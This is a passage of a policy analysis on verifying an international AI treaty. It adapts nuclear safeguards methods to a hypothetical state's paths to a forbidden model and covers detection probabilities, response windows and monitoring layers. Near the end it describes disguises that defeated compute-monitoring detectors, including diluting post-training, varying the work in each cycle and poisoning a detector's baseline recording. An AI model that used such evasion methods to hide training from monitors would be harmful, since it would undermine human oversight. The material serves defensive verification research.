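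Improving detection on only one path would not help much. If the inspectors put all their extra effort into the declared data centre and raised their chance of catching an undeclared run there from 20 to 51 per cent, State A would switch to the open-weights path, where their chance is still 20 per cent. By the Jülich group's measure, if a detected violation is half as bad for the inspectors as an undetected one, effectiveness is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10 per cent both before and after the extra effort. It rises to 100 per cent only when the inspectors also raise their chance of detection on the open-weights path above 30 per cent, because State A then does best by complying.

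### How much depends on the detection figures?

The uniform 20 per cent keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is too low in some cases and too high in others. If State A removed 1,000 of its 20,000 chips, inspectors would have a 23 per cent chance of finding a gap by checking five places at random, and a 90 per cent chance by checking 45. Post-training is much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container, and nobody has evidence for a 20 per cent chance of finding such a container.

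The inspectors' rights also matter. In a 2014 paper for ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, the Jülich group applied its method to two test states to compare states with and without the Additional Protocol. A similar comparison for State A would keep the 20 per cent for steps at the declared data centre and lower it to 5 per cent for all other steps, as if inspectors had little right to look elsewhere. The table also shows the detection needed if *b* is 1/9, the Jülich group's value.

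| Path | Needed, *b* = 1 | Needed, *b* = 1/9 | Achieved, 20% everywhere | Achieved, 5% away from the declared site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | 50% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Stolen weights | 33% | 82% | 36% | 10% |
| Open weights | 30% | 79% | 20% | 5% |
| Removed chips | 18% | 66% | 49% | 28% |
| Smuggled chips | 16% | 63% | 49% | 14% |

With the lower detection figures and a *b* of 1, the inspectors deter State A only from removing chips, because only that path requires it to take something from a place they watch and then do more work elsewhere. With a *b* of 1/9, they don't deter it from any path in either case.

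The stolen-weights result is especially fragile. It changes if the chance of detecting the post-training falls from 20 to 16 per cent, or if detection failures are not independent.

False alarms could also change the result. Suppose a compliant state faces a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation, which harms it half as much as being caught. The detection probability needed to deter the stolen-weights path then rises from 33 to 37 per cent, just above the 36 per cent the inspectors achieve.

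The Jülich group has not settled how much these inputs affect the results in general. Listner and colleagues call their influence "very complex" and leave a systematic test to future case studies. The IAEA seems to avoid the hardest of these numbers to estimate by setting how often its staff must look for undeclared activities. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* also describes this approach. An AI inspectorate could do the same for hidden post-training, for example by promising to review a state's purchases and research every three months without claiming to know its chance of finding anything.

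### What happens when methods improve?

Post-training a published model could become as easy as finishing a stolen one if State A's researchers learned how to close the gap between published models and the forbidden ability, or if someone published a stronger model. The grades for post-training would then fall from 3, 3, 1 to 1, 1, 0, and the path's length from 2.33 to 0.67. The path would be the shortest, so its value would be 1.

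| Path | Length before | Length after | Detection needed before | Detection needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.33 | 0.67 | 30% | 50% |
| Undeclared run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 40% |
| Stolen weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 33% | 25% |
| Removed chips | 4.67 | 4.67 | 18% | 12.5% |
| Smuggled chips | 5.33 | 5.33 | 16% | 11% |

It makes sense that the open-weights path moves from third place to first and needs more detection. But the detection requirements for the other four paths fall, even though nothing about those paths has changed. An undeclared run at State A's data centre would be just as useful and risky as before, yet an inspectorate that followed the formula would cut its checks there because of a discovery about published models.

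The requirements fall because the formula compares every path with the state's easiest one, so a new easiest path lowers the calculated value of all the others.

The same rule distorts comparisons between states. Suppose State B has signed the same treaty but has no declared data centre and no hackers able to steal a closed model. With current methods it has only the open-weights and smuggling paths, with the same grades as in State A. Its easiest path has a length of 2.33, so the detection needed is 50 per cent for open weights and 30 per cent for smuggling, compared with 30 and 16 per cent in State A. State B would get more inspection than State A on both paths, even though it has fewer ways to cheat.

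A fixed reference would solve both problems. Suppose analysts always divided 1.00, the length of the original undeclared run, by the length of the path. After methods improved, open weights would have a value of 1.5 and need a detection probability of 60 per cent, while the other four requirements would stay the same. States A and B would have the same requirements for identical paths. The members would have to agree on the reference, and some would presumably argue for one that made their own paths look long.

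The IAEA's coverage goals already seem to avoid the problem, because they depend on how long a path takes and what kinds of steps it involves, not on what else the state could do.

Better methods would probably shorten the hidden-site paths too. If training took a tenth of the compute, a site with 100 chips would be enough. The site's grades might fall to 1, 1, 1 and the grades for training there to 1, 1, 0. The removed-chips path would shrink from 4.67 to 2.67 and the smuggling path from 5.33 to 3.33. Measured against the easiest path, the detection needed would stay close to its original level, at 20 per cent for removed chips and 17 per cent for smuggling. Measured against the fixed reference, it would rise to 27 and 23 per cent, and the smaller site would be harder to find.

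### How much does the ranking depend on the rule?

Adding up weights is one way to combine grades, and analysts could reasonably choose another. The choice changes much of the ranking.

One problem is that nobody has a standard list of AI steps. The analysts treated the undeclared run as one step, but they could have separated falsifying the records from doing the training. If each part had a weight of 1.00, the path's length would double to 2.00, although State A would be doing exactly the same things. The path would now tie with stolen weights as the shortest, and the requirements for the other paths would rise because everything is measured against a longer path:

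- stolen weights from 33 to 50 per cent;
- open weights from 30 to 46 per cent;
- removed chips from 18 to 30 per cent;
- smuggled chips from 16 to 27 per cent.

Deterring the undeclared run would still take a 50 per cent chance of detection, but the inspectors' chance of detecting it would rise from 20 to 36 per cent, because each step counts as a separate opportunity. State A's most profitable violation would then be open weights, with an expected gain of 0.49, compared with 0.28 for the undeclared run. Analysts could therefore change the model's prediction by adding one box to a diagram.

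Nuclear analysts have less freedom here because the Physical Model already describes the standard processes, but they still need clear instructions. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes IAEA staff's experience with the agency's guide and suggests ways to make the forms for assessing steps clearer.

Adding up the weights of a path's steps can also hide a very hard step, as it can on a nuclear path. Analysts could instead rank each path by its hardest step. The open-weights path would then fall from third place to last, because post-training a published model has the highest weight in the table.

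The next table ranks the paths under six rules, using the original grades. An equals sign marks a tie. The last three rules each add up only one kind of grade.

| Path | Sum of weights | Hardest step | Worst single grade | Difficulty only | Time only | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2= |
| Stolen weights | 2 | 2 | 4= | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Open weights | 3 | 5 | 4= | 2 | 3 | 2= |
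| Removed chips | 4 | 3= | 2= | 4= | 4 | 4 |
| Smuggled chips | 5 | 3= | 2= | 4= | 5 | 5 |

Stolen weights rank anywhere from first to joint fourth, and open weights anywhere from second to last. The formula for value also fails under the cost-only rule, because stolen weights get a length of 0, which gives every other path a value of 0.

The results also depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. Using 0, 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the gap between hard and very hard is the same as the gap between very easy and easy. If analysts instead used 0, 1, 3 and 9, to treat very hard steps as much harder than the rest, the length of the open-weights path would be (9 + 9 + 1)/3 = 6.33, the same as the removed-chips path. The detection needed to deter State A from the open-weights path would fall to 14 per cent, so the inspectors' 20 per cent would be enough. Under the original scale, State A would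 have gained from taking that path.

Listner and colleagues took the three kinds of grade (difficulty, time and cost) from a method for judging how well reactor designs resist proliferation. The method was published by the Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries developing new reactors. None of the grades accounts for copying, so the length of a path doesn't depend on whether State A could share the resulting model with its allies.

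### What should analysts report instead?

The six rules produce different rankings but agree on some comparisons. For example, all six rank the undeclared run ahead of removed chips. Taking chips from the data centre has the same grades as the undeclared run, but State A would then still have to build a site and train there. Any rule under which extra work never raises a path's rank must therefore rank the undeclared run at least as high.

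By the same kind of reasoning, removed chips rank at least as high as smuggled chips. The two paths share their last two steps, and smuggling chips is no easier, quicker or cheaper than taking them from a declared site.

| Comparison | With current methods | After methods improve |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run and removed chips | Undeclared run ahead | Undeclared run ahead |
| Removed chips and smuggled chips | Removed chips ahead or level | Removed chips ahead or level |
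| Open weights and undeclared run | Depends on the rule | Open weights ahead or level |
| Open weights and stolen weights | Depends on the rule | Open weights ahead or level |
| Stolen weights and undeclared run | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

The analysts can't be confident in ranking open weights third before methods improve, but afterwards they can rank them first or joint first whichever rule they use. Post-training a published model would then be no harder, slower or more expensive than the undeclared run. It would also be the same as the last step of the stolen-weights path, with no theft needed first.

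These comparisons still depend on the grades, and the grades for time may have the same bias that Kim and colleagues found in nuclear estimates. Analysts should therefore report ranges. If a single grade in State A's table is wrong by one point, the path's length changes by 0.33. The stolen-weights path could be between 1.67 and 2.33, and the open-weights path between 2.00 and 2.67. These ranges overlap, so analysts should report the two paths as roughly equal. The undeclared run, between 0.67 and 1.33, would still be clearly the shortest.

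Time should also have its own column, because a combined score hides how long a path is expected to take. The IAEA uses that time to adjust how promptly inspectors must detect a path, according to *Natural Uranium Reactor Reference Document to Assist IAEA SEG Assessments* (Schanfein, Rynes and colleagues, 2019). The paths for removed chips and smuggled chips differ by only 0.67 in length, but if smuggling took a year longer, inspectors could leave more time between some of their checks.

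The analysts could report how much detection is needed under several values of *b* and several assumptions about hidden sites. State A would gain from an undeclared run in every version of the example where inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it, so the analysts could recommend more checks at the data centre without settling how much governments fear being caught. The case for relying on current checks against weight theft is much weaker, since it fails if the chance of detecting the post-training is a few percentage points lower.

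The analysts would also have to date their results. *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge* notes that a state's capabilities and the detectability of a path are subjective and can change in the long term. State A's paths could change order in a day if someone published a strong open-weight model, so the treaty's staff would need to repeat the ranking on a fixed schedule and after each major release.

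## How much time would a violation leave for a response?

If inspectors catch State A a week after it finishes training a forbidden model, State A already has the model. Other governments can stop a violation only if they learn of it early enough to act. The IAEA therefore bases how often it inspects a material on how quickly a state could turn that material into a weapon.

### The nuclear clock

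The IAEA calls this period the conversion time in its safeguards glossary, and estimates it at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched or natural uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the processes with substitute materials and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

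*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives the rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. In practice the match is loose. The old criteria allowed a month for separated plutonium, which is three or four times as long as a state would need to make bomb parts from plutonium metal.

For AI, the equivalent period would run from the first forbidden act to a working forbidden model. Inspectors would have less room for delay than in the nuclear case, because a state can run a forbidden model the same day it obtains one.

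### Training, post-training and theft

Suppose that a forbidden model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes the speed of an H100 as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and assumes that training uses all of it. Real runs are slower, because chips wait for one another and sometimes fail. If a run reaches 35 per cent of top speed, 10,000 chips would need:

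10²⁶ / (10,000 × 0.35 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 330 days

With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 33 days.

The 35 per cent is an assumption. Scher and colleagues assume half of top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which would make the two times about 117 and 12 days. Inspectors should probably plan for the shorter times, since American analysts have sometimes underestimated foreign nuclear programmes by years.

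Post-training can be much shorter. Running at 35 per cent of top speed, 100 H100s would take 33 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP, and 1,000 would take about three days. If the forbidden ability needed 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the 1,000 chips would take 330 days.

Someone who stole the weights of a forbidden model would not have to train it. Copying a two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, and the thief would then have to load the weights onto chips. Thieves might copy the file more slowly to avoid notice, but even a month of copying would help inspectors only if the victim noticed.

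Large declared data centres shorten the training path too. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. At 35 per cent of top speed, a site like Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Three days is a lower bound, because developers lose efficiency when they spread one run over so many chips. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

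### Construction time

A state that needs a hidden site has to build it first. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI reused a closed factory and that similar clusters took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI about 15 months.

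At xAI's speed, a state could build a site for 100,000 chips and complete the 33-day run in about five months. At the usual speed, it would need about 16 months. If a site for 10,000 chips also took 122 days to build, the state would finish after about 15 months. The larger site could produce the model ten months sooner, but it would draw about 100 MW and be hard to hide.

Construction gives inspectors extra time only if the state does not already have a suitable site. A government could openly build a data centre for lawful work and start the forbidden run once it opened, leaving only the 33 days for a response.

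### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

Some proposed treaties would pause AI development altogether. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper dated November 2026. In the model, two countries stop developing more capable AI, and one of them is six months ahead. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development, the response window is the time the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

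At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first, but it weakens as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research goes at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

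Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion is then about four times as large as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag.

Gan then assumes that both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause. With more compute, the follower's own research goes faster, *u* falls, and the catch-up time shrinks, although neither country's models have improved. A follower that breaks the agreement after 12 months needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that breaks it after 24 months needs 5.74.

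Deterrence needs more monitoring when the window is shorter. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times per month that it would reveal a secret programme. The chance of catching the follower within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race, and a country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2. Compared with complying, a country gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. By the same condition as the Jülich group's, deterrence needs a detection probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent.

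Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

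The cost reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. This happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

The date moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
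| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Month 31.8 is also the end of the period the game covers. From then on, the leader's planned restart at the end of the 36-month pause would come before the follower could catch up.

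### How far to trust the dates

Gan assumes the payoffs and says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control of AI. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan therefore presents month 18.9 as a result of the chosen inputs, not as a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

The calibration also fits the game poorly in two ways. First, it puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80 per cent if both countries race. If governments believed this, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart after catching the follower in a violation, so its threat to restart would not be credible. When the game includes these risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Second, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still does not reach the most advanced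 level of AI first, because the leader restarts on schedule and gets there at month 39.6. The window therefore matters in the way Gan describes only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The deterrence standard is also low, because at a detection probability of 32 per cent a country that cheated would escape detection in time about two times in three. To reach the 90 per cent that the IAEA used for sensitive facilities, *m* would have to be 0.19 at the start of the pause, and each country would pay about 5.2 for something worth 1.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would not close that gap. The countries in the example could agree on enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but would not pay for enough to be confident of catching it.

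The model's finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than its dates. If countries keep adding chips during a pause, a later violation will take less time. Growth in compute is the only thing that shortens the window in the model, so a treaty that limited the number of chips as well as their use would slow or stop the shrinking. Better algorithms, which the model has no separate term for, could still shorten the window.

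### Notice periods for leaving a treaty

A state can also escape a treaty's limits by withdrawing from it. Finke surveys the exit clauses of earlier treaties in a July 2026 paper on agreements to limit AI.

| Treaty | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| New START (2010) | 3 months |
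| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months |

Finke recommends a four-month withdrawal period for an AI treaty. Finke argues that if a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre, members should be able to leave before the data centre is finished. Construction could take as little as four months. A four-month withdrawal period is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

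The same clause also has to protect members from one another. Suppose a member lawfully builds a data centre with 100,000 chips and then gives notice of withdrawal. The others have four months before it may start a forbidden run and about another month before the run finishes. That is less than Gan's critical window of 6.89 months, but the two periods are not directly comparable. Withdrawal is public, so the others know at once and can prepare to restart on the same day, whereas a secret violation uses up part of the window before anyone notices.

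If inspectors found a 33-day run halfway through, a member that had to give four months' notice before resuming its own development would respond far too late. A treaty would need a separate rule letting members suspend the treaty's limits as soon as inspectors confirmed a violation.

Finke's agreement would last five years before members had to decide how to relax it, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's baseline. The comparison is rough because the agreement would cap training compute, which would let some progress continue. Still, a five-year agreement would probably have to tighten its monitoring over time.

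### How often inspectors would have to look

If inspectors came on a fixed monthly schedule, a violator would have almost a month between visits. Baker recommends that inspections of AI chips often come at random times and with short notice. Nuclear inspectors can give as little as two hours' notice for inspections at declared facilities in states with the Additional Protocol.

Random visits also make the required frequency easy to calculate. Suppose governments need 30 days to confirm a finding, agree on a response and carry it out, and any visit during a forbidden run would reveal the run. A visit would be useful only if it happened at least 30 days before the run ended, so the useful time is the length of the run minus 30 days. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one visit in that time, the average gap between visits has to be the useful time divided by 2.3.

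| Path | Time to a working model | Useful time for detection | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 declared chips | 330 days | 300 days | 130 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 declared chips | 33 days | 3 days | 1.3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 1.1 million declared chips | 3 days | None | No gap is short enough |
| Post-training, 10²⁵ FLOP on 1,000 chips | 330 days | 300 days | 130 days |
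| Post-training, 10²³ FLOP on 100 chips | 33 days | 3 days | 1.3 days |
| Stolen weights of a forbidden model | Hours to days | None | No gap is short enough |

If a visit had only a 50 per cent chance of revealing the run, inspectors would have to come twice as often.

Visits about three times a year would therefore be enough for a slow run at a declared site, but not for long. If better methods cut the compute needed by 3x in a year, the 330-day run would take 110 days, and the gap between visits would have to fall from 130 days to 35. A 10x cut would reduce the gap to 1.3 days, which in practice means permanent monitoring.

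Shavit proposes making each visit more revealing by having chips record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would check the records on a random sample of chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days after it ends, but the state would already have the model by then. To catch a run in progress, Shavit suggests setting the inspection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size. With a threshold about 13 times lower, the same owner would need 771 inspections a year.

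Visits help only at sites that inspectors know about. The 10²⁵ FLOP post-training run lasts as long as the slow training run, but its 1,000 chips could be at a hidden site. For such a site, the interval in the table could only set how often analysts review other evidence, and the 90 per cent chance would not apply.

No interval would leave time to respond to stolen weights or very short runs. The treaty would have to guard the weights to prevent theft, or stop the run automatically, because people could not react fast enough. Governments could also shorten the 30 days by agreeing in advance how they would respond.

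Late detection might still deter a state, depending on what a forbidden model is worth once the state has it. In the Jülich group's game, a violator faces the same penalty whenever inspectors catch it, even a year after a theft. In Gan's model, detection after the window closes is worthless, because the violator has already gained the advantage. The Jülich assumption is reasonable if the state still depends on foreign trade and chips, and other governments are willing to cut off both. Gan's is more realistic if the forbidden model gives the state a military or economic lead large enough to withstand the penalty.

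## Which steps do most AI paths share, and how could inspectors check them?

Inspectors can save effort by watching steps that many paths share. Ideally, they would watch a cut set, which is a group of steps that includes at least one step from every path.

To get material for a nuclear weapon, a state has to enrich uranium, reprocess irradiated fuel or targets, import finished material, or divert finished material held for civilian use, as Iraq set out to do with its research fuel in 1990. These four steps form a cut set, meaning that every path includes at least one of them. Mining uranium or secretly making targets to irradiate may help a state, but neither produces weapons-usable material without one of the four.

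If inspectors have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting each step in a cut set (a group of steps that includes at least one from every path), they have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting any given path. Checks on other steps can only raise that chance.

### A cut set for State A

The invented State A has five paths to a forbidden model. The undeclared run has only one step, training in the declared data centre. The open-weights path also has only one, post-training a published model, so any cut set must include both steps. Post-training is also the last step of the stolen-weights path. The paths through removed and smuggled chips both need a hidden site, so the smallest cut set has three steps: training in the declared data centre, post-training, and setting up a hidden site.

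| Step | Paths that pass through it | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train in the declared data centre | Undeclared run | 50% |
| Post-train a model that falls short | Stolen weights, open weights | 33% |
| Build a hidden site | Removed chips, smuggled chips | 18% |

The percentages come from the version of the example in which State A loses as much from being caught as it gains from its easiest path. Where two paths share a step, the table shows the higher requirement. Inspectors who did slightly better than these percentages would not need to look for thefts, missing chips or smugglers.

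Post-training undermines this plan because it may take only 100 chips, and nobody has shown a reliable way to find so few. Inspectors could address the theft path by guarding the weights instead, but on the open-weights path the only activity before post-training is a legal download.

### Why chip production comes closest

Every path that includes training needs AI chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten describe the market in *How to Catch a GPU*.

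| Stage of production | Who controls it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML | All |
| Advanced logic chips, which do the calculations | TSMC | Almost all |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic chips to their memory | TSMC | Dominant, with no alternative at comparable scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | All, among the three |

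In the worst case, governments could halt production of frontier AI chips by closing only a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. Uranium enrichment is harder to control in this respect, as Pakistan showed by developing its own centrifuge programme from stolen designs.

However, chip production is not a cut set, because a state can use chips that already exist. None of State A's five paths includes making a chip. State A already owns 20,000 chips, and its smugglers could buy more from existing stocks abroad. A state that steals or downloads a model needs even fewer chips.

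Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that existing chips equivalent to about a million H100s might remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced as many owners as they could. If one state held them all and ran them at half speed, it could do about 7.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the proposed bans allows.

Production controls would stop this stock from growing, but any chips that inspectors missed when the treaty began would become more useful as the compute needed for a given ability fell. If it fell 3x a year, 1,000 hidden chips could do after two years what takes 9,000 today. Eventually a state might also reach that ability with simpler chips that it could make in a smaller factory.

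### Technical objectives for the shared steps

State A's list omits rented chips, distillation and chips that a state hid before the treaty. With those included, the shared steps lead to five technical objectives.

| Technical objective | Paths that it covers |
|---|---|
| Detect undeclared training at declared sites | Undeclared run, rented chips |
| Detect chips leaving the declared stock | Removed chips, smuggled chips |
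| Detect undeclared computing sites | Removed chips, smuggled chips, chips hidden before the treaty |
| Detect weights leaving a developer's control | Stolen weights |
| Detect undeclared post-training | Stolen weights that need improving, open weights, distillation |

The IAEA gives priority to objectives that cover many paths, which for AI would favour detecting hidden sites and undeclared post-training. But it also considers how well it can address an objective, and inspectors would probably do worst on these two.

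### Correct and complete declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker et al.) adapts the IAEA's distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Owners of large amounts of AI compute would declare what they own and how they use it. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions.

| Question | What it tests | How a state might cheat |
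|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Correctness | Describe a training run as something else |
| Does the declared work obey the rules? | Correctness | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it lacks approval |
| Is all the use of known data centres declared? | Completeness | Run a forbidden job in unreported hours |
| Are all the data centres declared? | Completeness | Build a hidden site |

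These questions amount to a cut set for large violations, meaning that if inspectors could answer yes to all four, no large use of compute could have broken the rules. A state would look for the question that inspectors are worst at answering, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it with that question. For example, excellent monitoring of declared data centres would not make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

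A state could also commit several violations that are each too small to notice. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each question lower than the limit for the treaty as a whole, for example at half.

The scheme does not cover small post-training runs, and State A's hidden site, with 1,000 chips running for 117 days, is at best a borderline case.

### The six layers

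Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would address all four questions. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not had formal peer review.

**Chip security features.** A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job, such as a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, can run an agreed test on secret weights without showing them to the tester. Chipmakers already offer versions of these features, and AISI has used some in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

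Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack the current versions. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a chip after making it, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

**Network taps** would record a random sample of the data that passes between servers, and inspectors would check whether it fits the declared work. The strongest version would tap the links between individual chips, but manufacturers would first have to redesign the hardware around the chips. Taps are also useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and doesn't give inspectors the key.

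Sensors outside the chips would measure physical signals such as power use. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would control the cluster's chips, and the inspected state would control what information leaves it. If the declared work explained only part of the electricity used, or had taken unusually long, inspectors would suspect a hidden job. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, outlines a similar combination of purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. Neither exists yet at the scale a treaty would need.

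**Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies** are the other three layers. A whistleblower programme could show employees some of their employer's declarations, so they could spot false claims, and let them meet inspectors regularly in person. Interviewers could look for contradictions between employees' accounts. Intelligence agencies can work without the inspected state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Governments could start using all three quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that relies on a small, loyal team.

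Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent and think that any one of them, if complete, could verify an agreement. This claim is weakest for hidden sites. Chips could be built with a lock that stops them working without regular approval, but existing chips don't have one, so inspectors would have to find those some other way. A small, loyal team could also defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies all at once, so the chances of success on those three layers can't be combined as if they were independent.

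### Tests of monitoring devices

Some checks need no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Chips could also report their rough location by measuring how long signals take to reach several servers, but a capable state might extract a chip's secret key and fake its location.

In 2026 several researchers tested whether inspectors could recognise training from outside a chip. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips themselves and included 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else.

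Some disguises worked. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo's study, and to 43 per cent in the telemetry study, when operators diluted a form of post-training that takes little compute and adds only a small set of new weights. An extra test raised detection in Gargiulo's study back to at least 98 per cent. This matters for the open-weights path, where the whole violation may be a short post-training run.

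Kimpson tried a different approach, which does not require inspectors to guess how an operator might cheat. A detector learned the electrical pattern of declared activity on one H200 chip, such as answering prompts or sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of training, including training hidden in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

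An operator could defeat the detector by corrupting the recording of declared work used to set its alarm level. Kimpson's recording lasted about 28 minutes, and adding 90 seconds of training to it completely hid one kind of secret training without causing extra alarms that would have revealed the tampering. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training that resembles what an operator might hide.

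Scaling up would also be difficult. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, State A's 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 a day. That rate is unreliable because it comes from a single false alarm. Inspectors could probably combine signals from many chips, but Kimpson tested only one chip running a small model. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

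Inspectors can also use power readings to estimate the most hidden computing an operator could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured older Nvidia A100 chips. With power readings alone, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions, which included rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

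Even a 5.9 per cent margin could be too large, because in State A's data centre it would equal the full output of 1,180 H100s. If the A100 result applied there, State A could complete its forbidden 10²⁵ FLOP run within that margin in about 100 days, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A single power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than one for each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the cycle of computing and communication that training repeats about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 per cent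 of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent.

These results apply to data centres where training is the main job. The simulated run got nine tenths of the power available for AI work, and the data centres without that run still had four small training runs in the background. State A needs only a tenth of its data centre, so its run might look like one of those small runs.

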